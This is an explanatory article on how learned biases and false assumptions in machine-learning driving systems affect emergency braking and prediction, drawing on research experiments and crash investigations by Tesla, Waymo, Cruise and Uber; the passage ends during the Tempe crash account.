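# Learned biases in machine-learning driving systems and their effect in emergencies

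## How driving systems learn and what a learned bias is

A machine-learning driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using rules that are mostly fitted to recorded data, usually many hours of driving, rather than written by engineers. Engineers choose a type of model, a set of recordings and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the error is small. The resulting rule can agree with nearly every recording and still depend on the wrong thing. A *learned bias* is a systematic tendency that a model acquired from its training data and that does not match what should govern its output. Such a tendency may do no harm in ordinary traffic, and it matters most when a collision is seconds away and the rule that fitted the recordings gives the wrong action.

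### From sensors to steering

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how any autonomous robot works as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. In a car, the cycle usually has four stages. Perception turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects) into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist at a certain position and speed. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, its sensors register a changed scene and the cycle repeats. In practice, the stages run at the same time but at different rates, so the planner uses the latest perception output, which may be slightly out of date.

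Engineers traditionally built these stages as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this design with giving each module a clear objective and making failures fairly easy to trace. But developers may tune a detector to score well on detection, which is only loosely related to what the planner needs, and information that one module discards never reaches the next. An *end-to-end planner* is a model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Training uses errors in that path to adjust every part of the network, including the parts that process images.

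The earliest end-to-end driving systems mapped a camera image directly to a steering command, but most current ones contain recognisable components. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo, in remarks published in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid design with three components. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical codes. The second combines image and language processing to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. The third, a decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Training signals pass back through all three components, and a separate onboard layer checks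 the trajectories. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents the same three components.

In a modular system, a learned detector's bias can affect the plan only through the detector's outputs, but in an end-to-end planner any regularity in the input, even the texture of a wall, could affect braking. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can make a model rely too heavily on the car's own motion or on route signals and too little on the images, and that engineers then find it harder to identify the component at fault.

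### Copying the recorded driver

Imitation of recorded driving remains the dominant way to train these planners. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*: training a model to reproduce the recorded actions of a driver from the recorded observations. The data are N pairs, each holding an observation oᵢ (camera images, speed, the intended route) and the action aᵢ that the driver took. The model π, with parameters θ, outputs an action for each observation, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that action lies from the recorded one. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average difference:

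(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) write the same objective as a plain sum, which has its minimum at the same point.

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a network of about 1.36 million parameters on 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network outputs throttle, brake and steering values twenty times a second. On moments held out of training from the same recordings, its steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto notes that this figure describes situations the autopilot had reached and does not by itself show that the network can drive.

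Part of the reason is *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. When the model drives, its small errors carry the car to places the recorded driver never went, such as half a metre off the lane centre, so the training data contain no examples of what to do there. If the model errs at a rate ε per decision, and one error can spoil all the decisions that remain, the number of bad decisions in a run of T can grow in proportion to T²ε. At twenty decisions a second, T reaches 1,200 in a minute. This quadratic growth is a worst case, however. Kieto reports that the network drove for hours without a collision, but the roads had no other traffic, and this was an observation rather than a controlled measurement.

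The objective also does not measure why a model acts. Braking because a person is in the road scores the same as braking because of something that merely accompanies people in the road, provided the brake value is right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) divides the inputs into causes, which influenced the driver, and nuisance variables, which did not but may still correlate with the driver's actions. Its best-known example of a nuisance variable is a brake light on the dashboard. A cloned model may use either kind of input. *Causal confusion* is the failure in which an imitating model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of the action's cause.

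### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* compares a model's output with a recording, and the output does not affect what the model receives next. For example, a planner receives a recorded frame and proposes a path, and evaluators measure the distance between that path and the one the human drove. In a *closed-loop test*, usually run in a simulator, the model's actions move the car and so change what its sensors register next.

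Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies tests by what controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms control the other road users and the simulator generates the observations. *DriveE2E* combines simulated observations with replayed traffic, so a cyclist follows the recorded track even if the car is now in the way.

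Open-loop tests are repeatable and need little computing power, but they cannot measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests can, but they need more computing power, and their simulated scenes and road users may differ from real ones. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), earlier work found that more training data improved open-loop results along a steady power law, while the gains in closed-loop driving levelled off.

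### A planner that slows for a building

An example from *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remaining terms. A planner slows near a particular building façade because drivers in the logs often slowed there. Suppose the building stands beside a busy pedestrian crossing, and the drivers slowed for the people while the façade happened to be in view.

The link between façade and slowing is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that the two occur together in the data although neither causes the other. It arises from a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the model's input and the driver's behaviour and so makes them correlate. Here the confounder is location, because at the crossing the façade is in the camera image and the driver has people to slow for. If the planner learns the rule "slow when this façade appears", it has acquired a *shortcut*, a rule based on an easy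 cue that scores well on the training and test data but fails when either the cue or the true cause appears without the other. The shortcut may well be easier to learn than the correct rule, because a façade is large and looks much the same every day, while pedestrians are small, varied and often half hidden.

Ordinary testing does not expose a learned shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, while a shortcut works on both. In the paper's demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by where the shape stood in the frame. It scored well on new pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The façade rule would likewise pass an open-loop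 test on new recordings from the same street. It could also pass a closed-loop test there if the simulated pedestrians appear only where the façade does.

The planner slows on an empty street when the façade is in view, and it may not slow for a person at a crossing where the façade is absent. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pair of errors for junctions. If other cars in the data brake mainly at junctions, a planner may learn to treat the junction itself as the reason to slow, and then react too slowly to a car that brakes on an open stretch of road.

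### Observing a scene and setting it

Two probabilities express this difference exactly. P(action | scene) is how often drivers took an action among the recordings that show a given scene. P(action | do(scene)) is how often they would take it if someone set the scene, or one element of it, and left everything else unchanged. For the building, the first comes from counting how often drivers took the action in all clips that show the façade. Measuring the second would require covering and uncovering the façade with a screen, without moving the crossing or the people, and observing what drivers do.

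Some invented figures show how far apart the two can lie. Let 1,000 clips divide as follows.

| Place | Clips | Façade in view | Drivers who slow, façade in view or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | 200 | 180 | 80% |
| On quiet streets nearby | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Drivers slowed in 152 of the 260 clips that show the façade, or 58% (144 at the crossing and 8 elsewhere). They slowed in 88 of the 740 clips without it, or 12%. Given this difference, a model that fits P(action | scene) from the façade alone would probably treat it as a signal to slow.

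The *adjustment formula* removes the confounder's contribution. With S for the scene element, Y for the action and c for each value of the confounder C:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) P(c)

The formula averages how often drivers slowed at each kind of place with the façade in view, weighting each kind by how common it is overall. Simple counting gives the wrong answer because it weights each kind by how common it is among clips that show the façade, which gives the crossing most of the weight. With the figures above, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 whether the façade is in view or not, correctly showing that putting the façade in view does not change how often drivers slow. The same calculation for a person in the road would still show a large difference, because people do cause drivers to brake.

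Javidian and Valtorta's *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria* states as a theorem that the formula holds only if C satisfies the back-door criterion. Roughly, C must account for every route by which a common cause links S and Y, and must not be an effect of S. This condition is hard to meet with driving data because, as Tang and colleagues note, the confounder is usually hidden and has many dimensions, so no column in the data records it. The calculation also needs clips that break the pattern, such as the 20 at the crossing without the façade. If the façade had been in view in every clip from the crossing and in none from anywhere else, no number of clips would be enough to separate the effect of the façade from that of the crossing. Guo and colleagues make this point about any false link that holds across all the training environments, and conclude that the missing information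 has to come from outside the data, in their case from the physics of which objects could affect the car's path.

### Three faults that look alike

A car may fail to slow for a person at a crossing because its planner relies on a false cue, but other faults can cause the same behaviour and need different repairs.

One fault is a shortage of training examples. The brake was in use in only 2.0% of the short windows Kieto trained on, so a network that never braked would have had the right brake value in the other 98%. Turns made up about a tenth of the windows, and the error on right turns stayed at roughly twice the error on straight road. A model with too few examples of a case has no firm rule for it, and the natural remedy is to add more recordings of that case. Emergencies are rare, so they are especially exposed to this fault.

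A system can learn a false cue from abundant examples. Codevilla and colleagues found what they call the inertia problem. A stationary car in the logs nearly always stays stationary in the next moment, so the cloned planner learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and struggles to set off again. More recordings of the same kind only reinforce this association. Geirhos and colleagues see no sign that opportunities for shortcuts disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. The remedy is to train on recordings or altered scenes in which the cue and the cause do not occur together.

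Engineers can also write a false assumption into the system. In early self-driving software, according to Understanding AI, a programmer decided what the record for each vehicle would contain, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. The planner that used these records had no access to anything the programmer had left out. Codevilla and colleagues observe that systems with explicit models of causes such as traffic lights avoid the inertia problem but fail on obstacles that nobody thought to model. Unlike a learned bias, this kind of error is in the code or the specification, where an engineer can read it, and retraining does not remove it.

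For the car at the crossing, each fault would leave different evidence. Logs with hardly any crossings would suggest a shortage of examples. If the planner slows only after someone edits the façade into the image, it is relying on a false cue. If the software drops every object outside a fixed list of types, and the person was on a mobility scooter that matches none of them, the fault is in the list. These faults can occur together, because a hand-written list of object types determines the labels a detector learns from.

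### What counts as an emergency

An *emergency* is a situation in which the car will collide with something unless it brakes or steers away within a few seconds. One measure of urgency is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Guo and colleagues convert that time into an urgency score that rises towards one as impact approaches and is zero for objects on a diverging course.

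A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a person who steps out 28 metres ahead is two seconds away. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves about one second in total for perception, prediction, planning and the build-up of brake pressure. A broken-down lorry in plain view 300 metres ahead is not an emergency at that speed, but it becomes one if the planner takes too long to respond. Needless braking for a façade is not an emergency under the definition either, but it can cause one for a driver following closely.

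## False cues in detecting and locating obstacles

To brake for an obstacle in an emergency, a driving system must detect it and estimate its distance. A perception model can do both correctly on ordinary roads while relying on a cue that only tends to accompany the right answer. The clearest evidence concerns distance estimates from a single camera, because researchers have changed the candidate cues one at a time and measured the effect. Researchers have also documented failures in tests with reflective clothing and flashing emergency lights, but have not traced them to what a model learned.

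### Distance from a single camera

A single image contains no direct measurement of distance. A small car nearby and a large one further off can produce the same pattern of pixels, so a model that works from one image has to rely on assumptions about roads and vehicles. Two cues are plausible for driving images, according to van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*. One is apparent size. If the model recognises a car and has learned how tall cars are, then

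distance = true height × focal length / height in the image

The other is the point where the object meets the road:

distance = camera height × focal length / pixels below the horizon

In both formulas, the focal length is in pixels. The size rule works only for objects whose true height the model has learned. The ground-contact rule works for any object, as long as the road is flat, the object stands on it, and the camera's height and angle are known.

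Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, a public set of driving images from a camera fixed rigidly to a car. They cut cars out of some images, pasted them into free spaces in others, and moved each one in small steps to three times its original distance. In one set, the car both shrank and rose towards the horizon, as it would on a real road. In a second, it rose but kept its size. In the third, it shrank but its wheels stayed at the same height in the image.

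MonoDepth estimated distance well when both the position and the size of a car in the image changed. When only the position changed, its estimates were slightly too long and varied more. When only the size changed, its estimates stayed the same. The network had learned to judge distance from where an object meets the ground and made little use of the size of cars, even though cars were the most common objects in its training data.

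Under this rule, misjudging the position of an object's base causes a larger distance error when the object is farther away. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object whose base lies 50 pixels below the horizon is 1.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 30 metres away. If the model places the base 10 pixels too high, the estimate rises to 37.5 metres. At 60 metres, the base lies only 25 pixels below the horizon, and the same error gives an estimate of 100 metres.

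An object that does not touch the road where the model expects causes a different error. Suppose the model mistakes the rear edge of a trailer, half a metre above the road, for the point where the trailer touches the road. A trailer 30 metres away then appears to be 45 metres away, and the estimate stays 50% too high as the car approaches. The car in the earlier braking example needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If its planner waited until the estimated distance fell to 14 metres, the car would start to brake about 9 metres from the trailer and hit it at about 29 km/h.

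The rule also depends on the camera's tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate a camera tilting two or three degrees up or down. The horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth estimates moved by only about 71% of the true shift. In unaltered images, where the tilt came from the car's suspension and the slope of the road, it moved by 60%. The estimated distance to obstacles also changed with the tilt. This matters in an emergency because a car's nose dips when it brakes hard. With the camera above, a dip of one degree moves the whole scene up by about 17 pixels. If the network corrected 71% of that, the remaining 5 pixels would make an obstacle 30 metres away appear to be about 33 metres away.

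The same researchers then tested how the network detects an obstacle. When they removed the middle of a car and left its bottom and side edges, MonoDepth filled in almost the whole car. Without the bottom edge, it detected the two sides as separate thin objects. When they pasted a fridge and a dog on to the road, the depth map showed flat road where the objects stood. Both appeared once the researchers painted a dark shadow underneath, although the fridge showed up only as far as the gap between its doors. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so a strong dark edge is an easy cue for the bottom of an obstacle, but a load that has fallen off a lorry may not have such an edge.

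These altered images establish what MonoDepth depends on. The link to its training data is a strong inference, since KITTI has flat roads, one camera position and shadows under the cars, but van Dijk and de Croon did not confirm it by retraining the network on different roads. They also tested only one network and one dataset, so their results may not apply to newer depth models. A newer model must still assume something about object size, the ground or the camera to determine scale from a single image. A good score on KITTI would not show which assumption it uses, because an object's size and position indicate the same distance in unaltered images.

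### Unfamiliar poses

Neural networks can depend on a familiar view of an object to recognise it. Alcorn and colleagues (2018) reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool these networks. In the test, as described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the experimenter can turn an object to any orientation in a three-dimensional scene, and uses full access to a classifier's internal parameters to search for orientations that it classifies wrongly. The changes need not be small, unlike those in attacks that alter a few pixels.

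A search of this kind looks for the worst case, so it does not estimate how often a driver would meet such a view. However, some of the views it explores matter a great deal in an emergency. Nearly all photographs of lorries show them upright, but an approaching car also has to recognise an overturned lorry lying across a motorway.

A classifier that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may have seen too few of them in training, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as that a lorry has a row of wheels along its lower edge. The error looks the same in both cases. To distinguish the two causes, an experimenter could turn the lorry over but leave the wheels at the bottom of the image, and check whether recognition returns. The setting can also act as a cue. A network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell stars from moons, for example, relied on their position in the frame.

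In pedestrian tests, organisations that rate cars use mannequins built to a common specification so that sensors register them as people. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, warn that such specifications may encourage developers to design algorithms narrowly around the mannequin's usual appearance. Their experiment used the same mannequin in different clothes.

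### Reflective clothing at night

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Kidd and Spivey, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tested it on three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each system used at least one forward camera, and two also used radar. The cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. They dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in that arrangement help human drivers recognise the pattern of a person walking.

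The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for cars using low-beam headlights, so any figure below 100% means there was a collision.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | Some braking | 84% | 100% |
| White | Braking only with street lighting | About 34% | 100% |
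| Reflective jacket | 0% | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all trials but one |

The strips produced the worst result on both the Honda and the Mazda. Kidd and Spivey say the cause is unclear but suggest that bright strips on black clothing may have broken the human outline into separate pieces. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle.

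The differences between the cars narrow the possible explanations a little. Reflective material returns the headlights' light towards the car, and the glare may overwhelm the camera. That would explain why the Honda did not brake for the jacket or the strips. It fits the Mazda less well, because on an unlit road the Mazda braked harder for the large reflective jacket than for plain black clothing, and failed only with the strips. For the Mazda, the strips' pattern seems a more likely cause. The Subaru's results show that reflective clothing does not defeat every camera-based system. However, with one car of each model and at most three trials in each condition, the researchers reported only averages and did no statistical tests.

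They also left open whether the results apply to road workers and emergency crews, who usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent cloth instead of black. Fluorescent cloth might preserve the outline of a person. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes tests of such clothing. AAA drove four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 40 km/h towards an adult target crossing their path, at least five times in each condition. At night, the cars avoided the target in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothing, whereas the cars in AAA's similar 2019 tests never avoided it.

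The Honda Accord again had trouble with reflective clothing. By day it stopped in all ten runs, whatever the target wore. At night it braked in three of five runs when the target wore ordinary clothing. When the target wore the fluorescent and reflective outfit, the car never braked and hit the target at full speed in all five runs. The Toyota Camry avoided the target in all twenty runs. Across the four cars, the outfit's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

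Fluorescent cloth did not solve the problem for the Accord, and the outfit caused trouble only when headlights were the main source of light. With only five runs, all three successful interventions would fall in the ordinary-clothing group about one time in twelve even if clothing made no difference. The result is more credible because Kidd and Spivey found the same failure on another Honda model, with different reflective clothing.

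Both sets of tests measured how finished cars behaved. They did not examine the detectors or their training images, or retrain a system with more images of people in reflective clothing, so training data is only a suspected cause. The detector might have learned to recognize a person as one continuous dark or light shape, or its training images might have included too few people in workwear at night. The camera might also have delivered a poor image.

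### Flashing lights on a parked vehicle

Emergency crews add flashing lights to their vehicles so that drivers notice them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lights make object detectors less likely to detect the vehicles. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software that uses its output typically ignores objects that score below some threshold.

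The researchers fitted red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors found the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors swung below 0.4, and that of the fourth fluctuated similarly. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

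Feldman and colleagues measured a flashing blue light with a light sensor in the laboratory and found that it flashed about 1.3 times a second. The detectors' confidence that they were seeing the car oscillated at the same frequency when the lights were on, but not when they were off. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 11 metres during one cycle. Driving software often includes a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. The researchers added three different trackers to one detector, and none made up for the lost detections.

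Darkness made the effect much stronger. The researchers filmed a parked car from five metres away as evening fell, and the detectors' confidence stayed high as long as there was enough daylight or the emergency lights were off. One detector, Faster R-CNN, lost few detections with a blue light, but with red and blue lights its confidence in the car fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

Flare from the lights changes the colours of the car in the image, so image quality is part of the explanation. The team also examined the role of training data. The detectors had originally been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. BDD100K, a large driving dataset, had no images of active emergency lights at night, so the team added artificial flashes to about 27,500 of its night images and trained the detectors further on them. They also built a filter to remove flare from each frame. The table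 gives average confidence on real videos of emergency vehicles, with the share of detections above 0.5 in brackets.

| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

Retraining helped Faster R-CNN a great deal but made SSD worse. After retraining, YOLOv3 exceeded 0.5 confidence far more often but no longer reached 0.8, which it had done in 24% of detections before. Placing the flare filter in front of the original detectors, without retraining them, did not improve their average confidence.

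This pattern is consistent with a shortage of training examples, at least for Faster R-CNN, but does not prove one. The retraining used about 70,000 driving images, only some of which contained the artificial flashes. Feldman and colleagues did not report a comparison with detectors retrained on the same images without flashes, so the gain may come partly from training on ordinary driving images. The test images were of a kind that was rare or missing in the original training, which is distributional shift. The researchers did not identify a false cue that the detectors had learned to rely on, so the experiment gives no evidence of a spurious correlation.

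### The Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles

Feldman and colleagues began their work because of a series of crashes on American roads. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla cars that had struck vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. The cars were using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists sixteen such crashes between January 2018 and January 2022, all on motorways or similar roads. Most of the struck vehicles belonged to emergency services, but some were road-maintenance trucks.

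In most of the sixteen crashes, the forward-collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic braking intervened in about half. Some part of the software had therefore detected an obstacle, but too late. Where investigators had video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before the crash, or almost 250 metres at 110 km/h. By the definition used earlier, the situation became an emergency only because neither the car nor the driver responded in time.

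Late detection could explain this record. The system could also have detected the vehicle early but given it too little weight because it was stationary or seemed to be outside the lane, or detected it correctly but misjudged its motion. NHTSA did not publish evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. In October 2021 it asked Tesla about software updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in poor light, so Tesla had evidently worked on that problem, but the request does not establish that poor detection caused any of the sixteen crashes.

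By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had widened the scope far beyond emergency vehicles. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) covers 956 reported crashes, and investigators kept 467 of them for analysis. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention were too weak for a system that encouraged so much trust. Tesla's recall of about two million cars accordingly changed the controls and warnings. In the closing document, NHTSA made no finding about detectors, emergency lights or training data.

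*PaniCar* cannot fill that gap, because Feldman and colleagues used a Tesla camera but did not have access to Tesla's own detectors. They say that their findings may differ from the actual technical causes. They also call for an analysis of why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles, and note that Volvo's manual offers some explanations. NHTSA told them that some driver-assistance systems "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present" in certain circumstances, so it is reasonable to suspect that the lights contributed to some of the crashes. But the documented causes are still inattentive drivers and a system that did too little to keep them attentive, and a learned bias is unproven.

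### Children, adults and skin tone

The IIHS and AAA tests cannot show whether braking systems detect some groups of people less reliably than others, because both used an adult target and varied only its clothing and the lighting. If a detector misses children more often than adults, or people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, the cause could be a false cue, but it could also be scarce training examples or poor images.

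Children are shorter than adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. With the camera described above, a child 1.2 metres tall who stands 20 metres away is 60 pixels high in the image. An adult 1.75 metres tall is the same height in the image at 29 metres. If the detector finds adults at 29 metres but misses children at 20, in the same light and against similar backgrounds, a lack of pixels does not explain the misses. Developers could then count the children in the training images and retrain with more of them. If the gap closed as a result, that would suggest the detector had missed children because the training images included too few of them.

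A false cue could do harm even after the detector has found the child. With the same figures, a model that estimated distance from apparent size, and had learned that pedestrians are as tall as adults, would place the child 9 metres too far away. MonoDepth would avoid this error because it estimated distance from where an object meets the ground, not from its size.

Lighting complicates comparisons by skin tone. The Mazda in the IIHS tests cut its speed by 30% for a mannequin in black on an unlit road with low beams, and by 68% with high beams. The detector, its training data and the mannequin were the same, so illumination alone more than doubled the speed reduction. Street recordings also vary in clothing, time of day and background, so a fair comparison would match those conditions or alter only the skin tone in otherwise identical images. If a gap disappeared once brightness and contrast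 were equal, that would suggest image quality was the cause; otherwise, the likely cause would be the training data, either because it contained too few people with darker skin or because the detector had learned from it to treat lighter skin as a sign of a person.

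## False assumptions in predicting how others will move

A driving system that has detected a vehicle and measured its distance must still predict where that vehicle will be a few seconds later. If the software predicts that the vehicle will leave the lane or keep up its speed, the planner may not brake. Wrong predictions of this kind preceded two collisions in Phoenix, one in San Francisco and a fatal one in Tempe. The crash records describe the false assumptions fairly well, but they do not show that a model learned any of them. Researchers have looked for learned false cues in prediction by deleting road users from recorded scenes.

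### What a motion-prediction model does

A motion-prediction model receives each road user's type, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and its recent positions, speeds and headings. Most models also receive a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. The model predicts several possible paths for a chosen road user and gives each a probability. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recordings, each example lasts 9.1 seconds. The model receives roughly the first second and predicts the other eight.

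A common error measure is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. If y(t) is the road user's true position at time t, and ŷₖ(t) is its position on the k-th predicted path, then over T time steps

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖

The score depends only on the predicted path closest to the one the road user took, regardless of the probability the model gave it. A model can therefore score well even if it gives most of the probability to a path the road user did not take.

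Two regularities make prediction easier. A vehicle moves in the direction it points, because its tyres roll forwards and resist sliding sideways. It also moves as one rigid body, so one position and one heading are enough to locate every corner. Engineers may write these rules into the software, or a model may learn them from data. Skidding vehicles, badly towed vehicles and vehicles with a joint in the middle can break the rules, but they are rare in ordinary recordings, so a system that relies on the rules can still get a good average score. If one clip in 100,000 shows a vehicle moving sideways, and the model is wrong by 10 metres on that clip, the average error rises by only a tenth of a millimetre.

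### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the regulator NHTSA, the tow truck was driving straight along the centre turn lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. Because the pickup faced backwards, these were presumably its front wheels, which would have steered it out to one side.

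A Waymo car approached from behind in the travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. The repetition suggests a systematic error rather than a chance fault in one car's sensors.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. It does not report any failure to detect the pickup. Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but two assumptions would fit its description. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move along its own axis. At 10 metres per second and an angle of 20 degrees, a vehicle moving that way would shift sideways by 3.4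 metres every second, roughly the width of a lane. Or the software may have predicted that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally does. Under either prediction, the pickup would soon have left the Waymo car's lane, so the planner would have had little reason to brake. The point about braking is an inference, because the filing does not mention it.

Waymo began installing new software on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It did not say what it had changed, and it marked the cause of the defect as "not reported". The assumption could have been learned or programmed. A learned model could also have failed because it had seen too few vehicles towed at an angle. The training data for *LO-World* (2026), which forecasts a car's three-dimensional surroundings, had a similar gap. It contained no reversing, and the forecast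 surroundings became less complete in two examples where the car reversed.

### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the software had recognised that the bus could bend and predicted that its rear section would follow the path of its front section.

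According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software detected both sections of an articulated bus as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus slowed within a few seconds. Although the rear section was in view and slowing, the software continued to predict that the hidden front section would move forward and the rear would move with it, so the car started braking too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h.

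A prediction that assumes constant speed soon becomes badly wrong when the vehicle ahead brakes. If a bus slows at 2 metres per second squared, after three seconds it is 9 metres short of its predicted position. Treating the bus as a rigid body would probably have worked better in this case, because the prediction for the whole bus would then have been based on the speed of its visible rear.

Cruise released new software for all 300 vehicles two days after the collision and said its tests indicated that the error would not recur. Its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and encountered similar buses every day, but this was the only such collision. It depended on an unusual combination of positions, speeds and timing.

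The faulty part of the software arrived with a release on 12 January 2023. A release can contain new code, a retrained model or both, so this does not show whether the assumption was learned. The link between the two sections sounds like a rule an engineer wrote, and the quick repair is consistent with that, but a learned model could have produced the same prediction. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the version on NHTSA's form, the cause is again "not reported".

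### Reclassification and lost history in Tempe

Much more is known about the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published the data the system recorded and the rules the system used for prediction.

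Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its assumed goal, which depended on the object's type. The software usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, although it could extrapolate from the person's speed while it still classified them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

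The table summarises the classifications and predictions that the system recorded for the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
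| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking. The radar had first detected her when she was about 107 metres away, far enough for the car to stop with gentle braking of less than 2 metres per second squared.

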